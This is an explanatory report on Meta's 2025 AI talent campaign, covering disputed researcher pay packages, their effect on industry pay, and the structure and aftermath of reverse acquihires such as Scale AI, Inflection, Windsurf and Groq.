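# Industry effects of Meta's 2025 AI hiring: researcher pay and reverse acquihires

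## Meta's 2025 offers and their effect on AI researchers' pay

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to fill a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with researchers from rival companies, and offered some of them pay on the scale of professional athletes' contracts. Developers had given its newest language model, Llama 4, a lukewarm reception that spring, and Meta had lost several of its top AI researchers over the preceding years. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, personally recruited for the division. Meta made offers to individuals at OpenAI, Google, Apple and elsewhere. It also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead the new labs.

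The Scale deal was a reverse acquihire, in which a larger company hires a startup's leaders and key staff and licenses its technology or takes a minority stake, without buying the startup. In an ordinary acquihire, one company buys another mainly to obtain its staff.

Much of this pay is stock-based compensation, meaning shares or rights to shares, which the employer records as an expense at their estimated value. The shares vest, or become the employee's own, over a set period, commonly four years. Many vesting schedules begin with a cliff, an initial period in which no shares vest, so an employee who leaves before it ends gets none.

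### The dispute over $100 million

The best-known figure from the campaign came from a competitor, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. He told the podcast *Uncapped* in June 2025 that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", including "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in yearly pay. Nolan (2025) reported in *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff* that Altman also said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

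Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, disputed Altman's $100 million claim at an internal meeting. TechCrunch's *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* quotes him as objecting that Altman was "suggesting that we're doing this for every single person". Bosworth said that the market was hot, but "not that hot", and that the offers combined several things and were not sign-on bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office with Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, left for Meta that month, as did the other two. He called the $100 million story "fake news", according to Gerut's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*. When a commenter on X suggested that Altman had mentioned the number to make people with real offers feel underpaid, Beyer agreed and called it "a brilliant move".

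Wired published more specific figures soon afterwards, which OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* relays. Wired's sources said the largest packages reached $300 million over four years and could bring over $100 million in the first year alone. They said at least ten offers on this scale had gone to OpenAI staff. One senior researcher turned down the post of chief scientist. The packages included equity, and the first year's stock vested immediately. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* noted that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false.

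Much of the disagreement is about terminology and how many people were involved. A signing bonus is a lump sum, usually in cash, that the employer owes when a recruit joins. A total package adds up salary, bonuses and stock over several years, and most of its headline value depends on whether the recruit stays and on the share price. A package of $100 million over four years would not be unusual by Meta's standards for executives, though the same sum paid on the first day would be. The TechCrunch article put the pay of most of Meta's named officers at between $20 million and nearly $24 million a year, or up to nearly $96 million over four years.

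Immediate vesting makes a stock grant more like a signing bonus, though. Suppose a recruit is granted $300 million in stock that vests in equal parts over four years, with a one-year cliff. The recruit owns none of it until the first $75 million vests after twelve months. If instead the first year's stock is worth $100 million and vests at once, the recruit can sell it immediately, since Meta's shares trade publicly. The technology writer Siegler therefore judged that the reported offers were close to what Altman had described, even if the sum might not technically be a signing bonus.

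Wired's account is the most believable: Meta made a small number of nine-figure offers and many more that were merely very high. Bosworth's denial is consistent with this, since he objected to the idea that everyone was getting such terms. Beyer could speak only for himself and two colleagues. Altman had a motive to make the offers sound absurd, and Meta had a motive to play them down to its existing employees. Deedy Das, a venture capitalist, told Fortune that Zuckerberg had called potential recruits and promised them at least $2 million a year, Nolan reported. The median Meta employee earned $417,400 in 2024, according to a company filing cited by Gerut. A package of $300 million over four years averages $75 million a year, or about 180 times that median.

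### Reported packages and departures

Ruoming Pang led the Apple team that built the foundation models behind Apple Intelligence. Bloomberg reported that Meta hired him on a package of more than $200 million over several years, a figure repeated by Lutz (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*. Lutz gives a range of $305,000 to $581,000 a year for Meta's research scientists. Pang ran AI infrastructure for Meta's new labs and stayed about seven months. Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had pursued him for several of those months. Pang cannot have earned the whole multi-year package in that time, and neither he nor Meta has published the vesting terms that determine how much he kept.

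Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme and co-founded a small startup called Vercept, declined a $125 million offer from Meta. Zuckerberg then met him and doubled the offer to about $250 million over four years, of which Meta could pay up to $100 million in the first year, according to a New York Times report relayed by Asianet Newsable. Deitke accepted. His package is the clearest published example of the structure Wired described.

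The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, and it is also the most doubtful. Tulloch worked at Meta for 11 years and then at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg offered him $1 billion, which could have grown to $1.5 billion over at least six years with bonuses and stock performance, according to Startup Daily's *Expat Australian AI founder turns down Zuck's $1.5 billion offer*. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". He added that the value of any package depends on the stock, and denied that Meta had tried to buy Thinking Machines, according to Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?*.

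Tulloch turned that offer down. He joined Meta some months later for an undisclosed sum, so the $1.5 billion, a disputed figure for the earlier offer, should not be taken as his pay. He left in September 2026. Albergotti (2026) broke the news in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* and wrote that Tulloch had waited until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant. The Wall Street Journal named Anthropic as his next employer, but neither company had confirmed the move when TNW published *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving*.

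Another prominent recruit, Jiahui Yu, had left the month before to found a company, after about 14 months at the labs, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). Yu was one of 11 key hires whom Zuckerberg named when he announced the labs. Yu's team had by then released Muse Spark, the labs' first model, along with models for images and video.

### How the offers spread

Stock that vests over several years gives employees a reason to stay, because they forfeit the unvested part if they leave. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* explains that Meta's offers included large cash bonuses and compensation for the equity that recruits would give up. This removed the incentive to stay for unvested stock. Other employers can respond with retention bonuses, faster vesting, or additional shares that employees would forfeit by leaving. Rivals also hired key staff from Meta and from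 each other, which spread the higher pay to teams that Meta had never approached.

Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. In August 2025 OpenAI gave some of its research and engineering staff a one-time bonus. It had already signalled to investors that it would raise some employees' pay after Meta's hiring. Muppidi's *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* pointed out that giving new shares to staff shrinks the portion of the company that existing investors own.

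OpenAI also removed its vesting cliff. Accounts put the old cliff at either six months or a year, and both figures have a basis. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had shortened the cliff from 12 months to six in April and was now abolishing it. The April change came before Meta's campaign, so it cannot have been a response to it. Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive to recruits, who no longer risk losing all their equity if they leave or are dismissed early. But they also forfeit less if they accept another company's offer, so faster vesting is not purely a retention measure.

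Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Big Technology podcast in mid-2025 that the company would not match Meta's bids for individuals. Anthropic assigns each employee a level and pays by level, and Amodei thought it unfair for one person to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick them. The argument is partly about cost and morale, since matching one bid gives every other employee a reason to seek one.

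Anthropic was probably better placed than most companies to take this position. Even before the campaign, 80% of the employees it had hired at least two years earlier were still there, compared with 64% at Meta, according to SignalFire, an investment firm whose figures Nolan cites. Parity within a company is also compatible with very high pay for everyone in it, and TNW reported in August 2026 that Anthropic paid the highest salaries in the industry.

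### What the averages measure

Reports of individual packages are mostly hearsay, and company accounts are a more reliable guide to pay in general. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 employees, according to TechSpot's report on figures the company gave investors. Adjusted for inflation, that is seven times what Google paid in stock per employee in 2003, the year before it went public.

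Multiplying these figures gives about $6 billion. Calcalist reports that OpenAI spends 46% of its revenue on salaries and benefits. The arithmetic suggests that the 46% covers only stock, since $6 billion is 46% of the roughly $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025. Cash salaries would be an additional expense.

The accounts of OpenAI's UK subsidiary list salaries and share awards separately. The subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Wages and salaries made up £87.3 million of this, or about £794,000 per person, and share awards £168 million, or about £1.5 million per person. The rest went to pensions and other benefits. Total staff spending in 2024 was £60.7 million.

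That is a fourfold rise in one year, because the number of employees and their average pay both about doubled. Average pay, counting salary and shares, had been £1.1 million a year earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. Anthropic's UK arm had much lower staff costs per employee, at almost £560,000, according to City AM's *Anthropic*, an article on accounts filed before OpenAI's 2025 figures came out.

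These figures cover all staff, not just researchers. OpenAI's London office also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs, but the largest packages go to researchers, and a few of those can raise the mean a lot. If ten of the 110 had cost £10 million each, the other hundred would have averaged about £1.6 million, and most of them could have earned less than that. Fortune (2026) found that many of OpenAI's advertised jobs in the United States have salaries starting at over $200,000 before equity.

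Stock expense also rises with the company's valuation. An employer that grants a recruit 1,000 shares when each is worth $100 records an expense of $100,000 over the vesting period. If the share price triples, the same grant to the next recruit produces an expense of $300,000. The employer can offset this by granting fewer shares, but it has little reason to do so when it is bidding against other companies. OpenAI was worth about $165 billion in late 2024, judging by a comparison with Nvidia that Sherwood News made at the time. Its employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, and a year later, Ingham writes, it was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion.

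### How much of the rise came from Meta

AI researchers were highly paid long before Meta began its hiring campaign in June 2025. OpenAI, then a small non-profit, paid one top researcher more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*. By early 2025, its leading researchers reportedly earned more than $10 million a year. Nolan wrote, citing Reuters, that OpenAI had offered retention bonuses of over $2 million and equity packages of over $20 million to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence, the startup of its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Google DeepMind was reportedly paying some researchers their full salary for six to twelve months on condition that they did not work for a competitor.

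Growth in staff and in the share price could account for the whole increase in OpenAI's stock-based compensation from 2024 to 2025, without any effect from Meta. OpenAI told investors that this compensation had already grown more than fivefold in 2024, Muppidi reported. In the first half of that year alone it came to $1.5 billion. Sherwood News calculated that this was $400,000 to $2 million per employee for six months, depending on how many people OpenAI employed at the time. Doubled for a full year, the range is $800,000 to $4 million, which includes the 2025 average of $1.5 million. If the second half of 2024 cost at least as much as the first, the total for that year was at least $3 billion, and the $6 billion in 2025 was at most twice the 2024 total. OpenAI's valuation tripled over roughly the same period.

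The evidence suggests that Meta's offers had some effect on pay. The Wall Street Journal attributed the pressure on OpenAI to raise pay that summer directly to Zuckerberg's offers, and the August bonuses followed the departures within weeks. The UK figures, which show pay per head doubling in 2025, are consistent with this, though they too include the rise in the valuation. The evidence is strongest for the top of the market, where the largest reported packages rose from about $20 million in equity to $200 million or more within a few months, with part of the money paid in the first year. There is much less evidence for the average employee of an AI company. Nobody has published a comparison that holds valuation and job type constant, so any percentage for Meta's share of the rise would be a guess.

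On Meta's July 2025 earnings call, its finance chief, Susan Li, said she expected infrastructure to be the largest driver of cost growth in 2026. She expected employee compensation to be the second largest, as Meta added technical staff and paid its 2025 hires for a full year. A rough upper limit shows why this order is plausible. If all 50 members of the team Zuckerberg was reportedly assembling had earned $75 million a year, their pay would have totaled $3.75 billion, about 4% of Meta's $95 billion in costs and expenses in 2024.

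The money also did not reach the wider workforce. Meta cut jobs in May 2026, the same spring it hired five founding members of Thinking Machines, by TNW's count. SignalFire reported in 2025 that new graduates made up 7% of hires at the largest technology companies, less than half the 2019 level.

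## How the Scale, Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf deals were built

The largest payment of Meta's 2025 campaign went to the shareholders of Scale AI. Microsoft had already carried out a reverse acquihire in March 2024 with Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi, and Google had followed that August with Character.AI, another chatbot company. Amazon also hired the chief executive and key employees of the startup Adept in 2024 and licensed its AI systems and datasets, according to *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025). Google made a second reverse acquihire in July 2025 with Windsurf, which had developed an AI coding assistant.

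Meta bought equity in Scale and took no control of it. Microsoft and Google paid for licences and took no controlling stake.

| | Scale AI and Meta | Inflection and Microsoft | Character.AI and Google | Windsurf and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2025 | March 2024 | August 2024 | July 2025 |
| Reported price | $14.3 billion | About $650 million | No exact figure; millions went to investors | $2.4 billion |
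| What the buyer received besides staff | A 49% non-voting stake and a closer supply relationship | A non-exclusive licence and a waiver of claims over the hiring | A licence | A non-exclusive licence |
| Who moved | Alexandr Wang and a small group, out of about 1,500 employees | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 employees | The co-founders and other key staff | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and research and development staff |
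| Who received the money | Shareholders and employees with vested equity | Inflection, which repaid its investors | Investors received cash; no official breakdown | No official breakdown |
| What stayed with the startup | Its business, technology and nearly all its staff | Ownership of its technology and of Pi | The company itself | Its remaining business, which Cognition AI bought that month |

### Meta's stake in Scale

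A price of $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale implies a valuation of about $29.2 billion, which matches the figure of over $29 billion that Scale announced. Other sources give different prices. The Information reported $14.8 billion before the deal was final, and Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Scale, put it at $14.35 billion. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Susan Li said that the company had made $15.1 billion of non-marketable equity investments (stakes that do not trade on an exchange) in the quarter. The Scale stake made up nearly all of that.

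Scale distributed Meta's payment to its shareholders and to employees with vested equity, whereas a startup in an ordinary funding round keeps the money and spends it on growth. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* described the payment as a dividend. Because recipients kept their shares, venture capital firms could return cash to their own backers and still profit if Scale grew.

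Suppose Scale had 100 shares before the deal. To give Meta 49%, it would issue about 96 new ones. The owner of one original share would keep it, but their stake would fall from 1% to about 0.51%. If Scale paid out Meta's whole payment equally across the original shares, that owner would receive 1% of it, or $143 million. Accel, which first backed Scale almost a decade earlier, expected more than $2.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Backer Accel Set for $2.5 Billion Windfall on Meta Deal* (2025). That is over 17% of Meta's payment.

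Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, about twice what the stake was worth at the company's previous valuation. The Information put that valuation at $13.8 billion in 2024, which makes 49% worth about $6.8 billion. Some of the $7.5 billion difference probably reflects growth in Scale's business, whose revenue Newcomer expected to reach $2 billion in 2025. The rest is a rough guide to what Meta was willing to pay for Wang, his colleagues and a closer relationship with a supplier. The full $14.3 billion overstates the cost of hiring Wang, because Meta also got nearly half of a substantial business.

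Accounts differ on who votes Meta's shares in Scale. A Scale spokesperson said that Meta would have no voting power, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) also called the stake non-voting. But before the deal was final, a person familiar with the terms told Newcomer that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously had voting control of Scale. That would give a Meta employee a large say in Scale's decisions, whereas non-voting shares would leave control with Scale's other shareholders. The non-voting account is better supported because it comes from Scale itself and from reports on the completed deal.

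Wang also kept his seat on Scale's board. Two sources told Reuters that his access to information would be restricted, according to *Meta's $14.8B Scale AI deal seen as new test for AI partnerships* (Daily Sabah, 2025). Scale's customers included Microsoft and OpenAI, and a director with full access could have learned a lot about what they were working on. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, replaced Wang as interim chief executive.

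The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025) cites a CNBC report that Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risk of a full acquisition. David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, told Reuters that a non-voting minority stake was a smart choice and gave Meta "a lot of protection". But US regulators can also investigate deals that give the buyer no control, according to Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025). Enterprise Value's blog analysis *If I Did It* argues that Meta could have achieved the same ends with less legal risk.

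Keeping Scale independent also made commercial sense, because many of its customers competed with Meta and were unlikely to send their data to a Meta subsidiary. Reuters judged that the companies had designed the deal to avoid cutting Meta's rivals off from Scale's services or giving Meta an inside view of their work.

Meta and Scale called the deal a partnership, and Meta said they would work together more on producing data for AI models. Droege wrote in an open letter that the deal, unlike some others in AI, was "not a pivot or a winding down", and that Scale remained independent. Newcomer reported that Scale had pitched the deal to investors as similar to Microsoft's long-running investment in OpenAI. One later-stage backer was unconvinced, saying, "There's not a future of Scale as Scale."

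### Microsoft's licence from Inflection

The Inflection deal is the best documented of the four, because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes several agreements, though the CMA removed the sums before publication. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees and took a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. For a separate payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft also increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and agreed that some of its new employees would give the startup technical support during a transition period.

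Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, largely for the licence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). Siegler's *This is Expensive Coffee* quotes The Information's breakdown of $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver, plus a renegotiated credit line of $140 million. Including the pay of the people who moved, the deal was probably worth more than $1 billion, a source with direct knowledge told Fast Company Middle East.

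Inflection used the licence fee to help repay its investors. Those in its first major funding round, which raised $225 million, were due 1.5 times their investment, and those in the $1.3 billion round of 2023 were due 1.1 times theirs. The total was almost $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft paid. Inflection made up the difference from its remaining cash, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. If all of the investment had been in cash, Inflection would have needed about $1.1 billion of its own to cover the repayments. Siegler suspected that a large part had come as cloud computing credit, which would leave less to repay. Either way, much of what the investors received was probably their own unspent money.

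Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection and sat on Microsoft's board, wrote on LinkedIn that all of Inflection's investors would have "a good outcome". om.co's *Microsoft's brazen AI inflection* (2024) described $650 million as an unusually high price for a model that had had so little success in the market.

The licence makes more sense as legal protection. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted its new employees to be able to use their know-how without the risk of litigation. A Microsoft source similarly told The Information that Inflection's investors might sue if its former staff built similar AI at Microsoft, even without using Inflection's software. Siegler thought Microsoft would have skipped the licence if it could have got away with it.

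Microsoft also said that buying Inflection outright would have brought no material synergies, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no interest in a second one, in Pi's users or in another trademark. This is a plausible business reason for leaving part of a startup behind, and it would apply even without merger law. But the CMA wrote that Microsoft's internal documents supported the explanation only "to an extent". Some of them indicated additional motives, which the CMA redacted.

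Inflection kept ownership of its products and intellectual property and could license them to other companies. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI to businesses. Fortune (2024) cited a Forbes report that Microsoft took no equity stake in the deal, but Microsoft was already a shareholder because it had invested in both of Inflection's funding rounds.

### Google's deals with Character.AI and Windsurf

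Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its co-founders without buying the company. Axios wrote that Character.AI's investors received millions, but it gave no total price. Wingfield and Varnham O'Regan described the founders as moving to Google in exchange for that money. They noted that this deal and Microsoft's deal with Inflection had both, at least at first, avoided the scrutiny regulators give to conventional acquisitions.

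Google made its deal with Windsurf after OpenAI's planned purchase of the startup fell through. It paid $2.4 billion, according to a letter to the US antitrust agencies from Senator Warren's office (2026). Google received a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and members of the research and development team. According to the letter, Google wanted to improve the coding abilities of its Gemini models.

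The letter also calls the Scale and Windsurf deals "de facto mergers" and alleges that the buyers were apparently trying to bypass merger review. This is a critic's inference from how the deals were built. It fits their timing and terms, but there is less direct evidence of Google's reasons than of Microsoft's, which the CMA could check against internal documents.

### What the buyers gained over ordinary hiring

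A company that wants a startup's engineers can always offer them jobs one by one, but some will refuse, others will arrive months apart, and the company then has to turn them into a team. Microsoft argued that it had done little more than hire Inflection's employees individually. It told the CMA that the employees had each chosen to resign and that its offers did not depend on a minimum number of them accepting.

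The CMA disagreed, finding that Microsoft had gained a group with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", which could start on Microsoft's products immediately. Separate hires would not have provided this. The argument applies best to Inflection, where almost everyone moved. It applies fairly well to Windsurf, whose leaders and researchers had built a coding product together, but hardly at all to Scale, where Meta took a few people and left the organisation in place.

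A licence also gives the buyer the right to use what the team has already built. Engineers cannot easily forget the methods they developed at their last job, and their former employer may own those methods. The licence removes most of this legal risk, as long as its terms cover the work. The startup can still license the same technology to a competitor, but the buyer may not mind. The CMA observed that AI technology can quickly become obsolete, and that old intellectual property is unlikely to stay competitive without a skilled team to develop it. Inflection still owned its models, but most of the people who knew how to improve them worked for Microsoft.

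The payments also secured the consent of investors, who have good reason to object when a startup loses its leaders. If Microsoft had only hired the staff, Inflection's shareholders would have been left with a much weaker company and possibly a lawsuit. Instead they got their money back with a modest profit and gave up their claims over the hiring. Scale's shareholders got a large payout and kept their shares. Both Microsoft and Meta paid well over what they needed to persuade the recruits.

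The main difference between a minority stake and a licence is that a stake gives the buyer a share of the company's later gains and losses. Meta holds 49% of Scale, so if Scale's value fell by half from $29.2 billion, Meta's stake would be worth about $7.2 billion less than it paid. If Inflection failed, Microsoft could still use the technology it licensed, though it might lose money on the Inflection shares it bought earlier and on its loans to the company.

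The two forms also suit different kinds of startup. Scale mainly sold a service that depended on a large network of workers. Meta wanted to keep buying that service, and a licence to Scale's software would not have secured it. Microsoft did not need Inflection's chatbot to keep running, so a licence and the staff were enough.

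## What happened to the companies and staff left behind

### Scale AI

Scale kept its technology and nearly all its staff, but it lost customers because of Meta's stake. In June 2025 Google and others began to withdraw because a competitor now half owned Scale, and the data they sent it could reveal their plans. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year, Reuters reported. That is a tenth of the $2 billion in revenue that Newcomer had expected for Scale in 2025.

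OpenAI also stopped using Scale, but it had started cutting back months before the deal and spent far less than Google. Meta's stake is therefore a much better explanation for Google's departure than for OpenAI's.

In July 2025 Scale cut 200 employees, about 14% of its workforce, and ended work with 500 contractors. Jason Droege, then its interim chief executive, told staff that Scale had expanded its generative AI business too quickly over the previous year and added too many layers of management. He also cited shifts in demand. Both causes probably contributed. Meta did not cause the over-hiring before June, but Scale could have used more of the extra capacity if Google had stayed. Reports of pay cuts followed in December. Those cuts are harder to attribute to the deal alone, because rival suppliers had been competing for Scale's former customers for six months.

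Scale has since turned towards businesses and governments. Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became chief executive on 10 August 2026. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interpreted his appointment as a move into enterprise AI. Scale had added BP and the Mayo Clinic as customers and expanded its work for the US and other governments, according to CFi.CN's *Scale AI任命前谷歌云高管任CEO 加速AI数据业务扩张* (2026). In October it announced an office in Dubai's financial centre (Combs, 2026, *Scale AI establishes Dubai office*).

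Mohamed describes Scale's government business in *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a post on the company's blog. He writes that Scale has worked on dozens of AI systems now in use, and argues that an agency's choice of model matters less than its decision on how much of the system to build or buy. This work differs from supplying training data to the companies that make the models, though Scale already worked for the US Defense Department before Meta invested.

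Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) lists EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the Defense Department as customers of Scale. Meta is the only leading AI developer among them. Other developers may still buy from Scale, but if the company had won Google back, it would probably want to advertise that. The same article names Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, as Scale's chairman.

Sina Finance puts Scale's last confirmed valuation at the $29 billion implied by Meta's investment. That figure predates the loss of customers and does not indicate what Scale is worth now. Revenue would be a better measure, but Scale is private and does not have to publish it.

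### Windsurf, Inflection and Character.AI

Google hired about 40 people from Windsurf and left roughly 200 behind. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that half of the $2.4 billion Google paid went to investors and half to pay packages for the people it hired. Some employees who had joined Windsurf in the previous year received nothing from the deal.

Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of Windsurf three days after Google's deal, including the product, the brand and the remaining staff. Cognition announced that every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds, waived their vesting cliffs and accelerated vesting for work they had already done.

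The Windsurf employees' jobs were less secure. Within about three weeks, Cognition laid off 30 of them and offered the others buyouts worth nine months' salary, according to The Information. Cognition chose these terms, which Google's deal did not require. Windsurf is therefore poor evidence that employees left behind will do well when no second buyer appears.

Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch in November 2024 that the company was no longer competing to build the next generation of AI models. It had bought three smaller startups to help it sell AI tools to businesses instead. The immediate cause of the change was the loss of its staff to Microsoft. But Inflection had few paying customers before they left, and each new model cost more to train than the last, so it might have had to stop competing anyway.

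Character.AI operated for two years after Google hired its founders, then announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, but the sale still needs court approval. The company wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that its service would keep running.

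Character.AI's fall in value is weak evidence about the effects of reverse acquihires. Families had sued the company over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots, and the death behind the first suit occurred in February 2024, six months before Google's deal. The suits would have been a heavy burden even if the founders had stayed. The founders' departure may have made a recovery harder, but nobody can separate that effect from the cost and publicity of the litigation. The drop from a valuation of over $1 billion to $32 million also overstates what investors lost, because they had already received money from Google's deal in 2024.

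### Who gets paid in a licence deal

When a buyer acquires a whole company, set rules determine what each shareholder receives. Investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them take their investment back first or share in the proceeds in proportion to their holdings. Employees usually hold common shares and divide what is left. Shareholders of a Delaware company normally vote on a merger, and those who object can often ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares.

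A licence deal does not automatically trigger these rules. The buyer pays the startup a fee, the startup keeps the same owners, and its board decides how much of the fee to pass on to them. The buyer separately decides what to offer the people it hires. An early employee who left years ago may still own shares but will get no job offer, so what they receive depends entirely on the board.

This creates a conflict of interest, because the founders who negotiate the deal are often among the people the buyer hires. For a founder who owns 10% of the startup, an extra dollar of licence fee is worth at most ten cents, while an extra dollar of pay from the buyer is worth a full dollar. The buyer may not care how its money is divided, so the founder has a reason to ask for more pay and a smaller fee. A board can guard against this by having directors who are not moving negotiate the fee, or by asking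 shareholders to vote.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

The largest deal of this kind is Nvidia's with Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models. The companies announced it on 24 December 2025, and the press put its value at about $20 billion. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Groq remained a separate company under Simon Edwards, previously its finance chief, and kept its cloud business.

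Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) confirms most of the price. Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and agreed to pay another $4 billion, including interest, within a year. It bought none of Groq's shares, customer contracts or existing products. A later quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026) shows that it still owed nearly all of the $4 billion in late April.

In its accounts, Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion, about 15% of the total, and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to specific assets. It attributed the goodwill mainly to Groq's workforce and to future development of the licensed technology. Goodwill does not directly measure the value of the staff, but the figures suggest that Nvidia paid mostly for the team and what it would build next.

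The other $3 billion went to some of Groq's executives and employees as Nvidia stock that vests over time, according to a lawsuit described in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실* (Kwon, 2026), which cites CNBC and the Financial Times. Nvidia's note on the Groq purchase does not include this stock. That is consistent with the lawsuit's claim, because companies generally record stock granted for future work as pay, not as part of a purchase price.

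Axios' *Scoop* (2025) set out how Groq planned to treat each group, citing people close to the deal:

| Group | Vested shares | Unvested shares and other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Most shareholders | A payment per share based on a $20 billion valuation | About 85% up front, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of 2026 |
| Staff who moved to Nvidia | Cash | Nvidia stock of the same value, vesting on a schedule |
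| About 50 of those who moved | Cash | Cash, with all vesting accelerated |
| Staff who stayed at Groq | A payment for their shares | A package that includes a financial interest in the continuing company |

Groq also dropped the vesting cliff for anyone who had worked there for less than a year, whether they moved to Nvidia or stayed. Axios reported that about 90% of Groq's employees were joining Nvidia. Kwon puts the number at 150 to 200 engineers, which may leave out other staff.

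### The engineers' lawsuit

Two former Groq engineers who had held Groq shares sued in Delaware on 2 October 2026. According to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, they allege that the board handed Groq's technology and engineers to Nvidia without a shareholder vote or a process designed to get the best price. They say ordinary shareholders lost billions and were left with little more than a shell.

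Accounts differ on whom the former Groq engineers sued. Kwon lists Nvidia among the defendants, while Law360 names only Groq's directors and a former officer. Law360 is more likely to be right because it summarises the complaint itself and the allegations are mostly about what the board failed to do. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) also describes a suit against the board.

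Kwon reported that Groq said the suit has no merit and that it would defend itself vigorously. Groq also said the agreement had delivered substantial value to the company, its investors and its employees.

Part of the alleged loss comes from tax. In an ordinary sale of shares, the buyer pays the shareholders, and only they owe tax on the gain. Here Nvidia paid the $17 billion to Groq, which may owe corporate tax on it before distributing the rest. At the 21% federal rate, the bill could reach about $3.6 billion if the whole fee were taxable, though Groq's past losses and other deductions would reduce it. Nvidia benefits from the same structure because it can deduct the goodwill from its taxable income, which a buyer of shares usually cannot do.

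A former engineer who owned 0.01% of Groq would have received about $2 million if Nvidia had bought the whole company for $20 billion. If Groq divided the $17 billion fee equally among all its shares, the engineer would get $1.7 million, or about $1.3 million if Groq first paid the full 21% in tax.

The terms Axios reported would be better for the engineer. If the $3 billion in Nvidia stock replaced unvested shares at the same price, the remaining shares would be worth $17 billion at the $20 billion valuation, which equals the licence fee. The engineer would then receive the full $2 million, provided that Groq could cover its tax bill from other money. So the stock pool alone does not prove that other shareholders lost out. Whether they did depends largely on how much tax Groq owed, what it paid per share, and whether an open sale would have brought in more than $20 billion.

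The Groq deal also went ahead without a shareholder vote, which Delaware law requires for a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets. Groq can argue that it sold nothing, since it still owns its technology and can license it to others. The engineers can reply that a chip designer without most of its engineers has given up its main asset. A ruling in their favour would make reverse acquihires slower and less attractive to buyers, even if competition authorities took no action. The Justice Department is separately investigating whether the deal avoided merger review.

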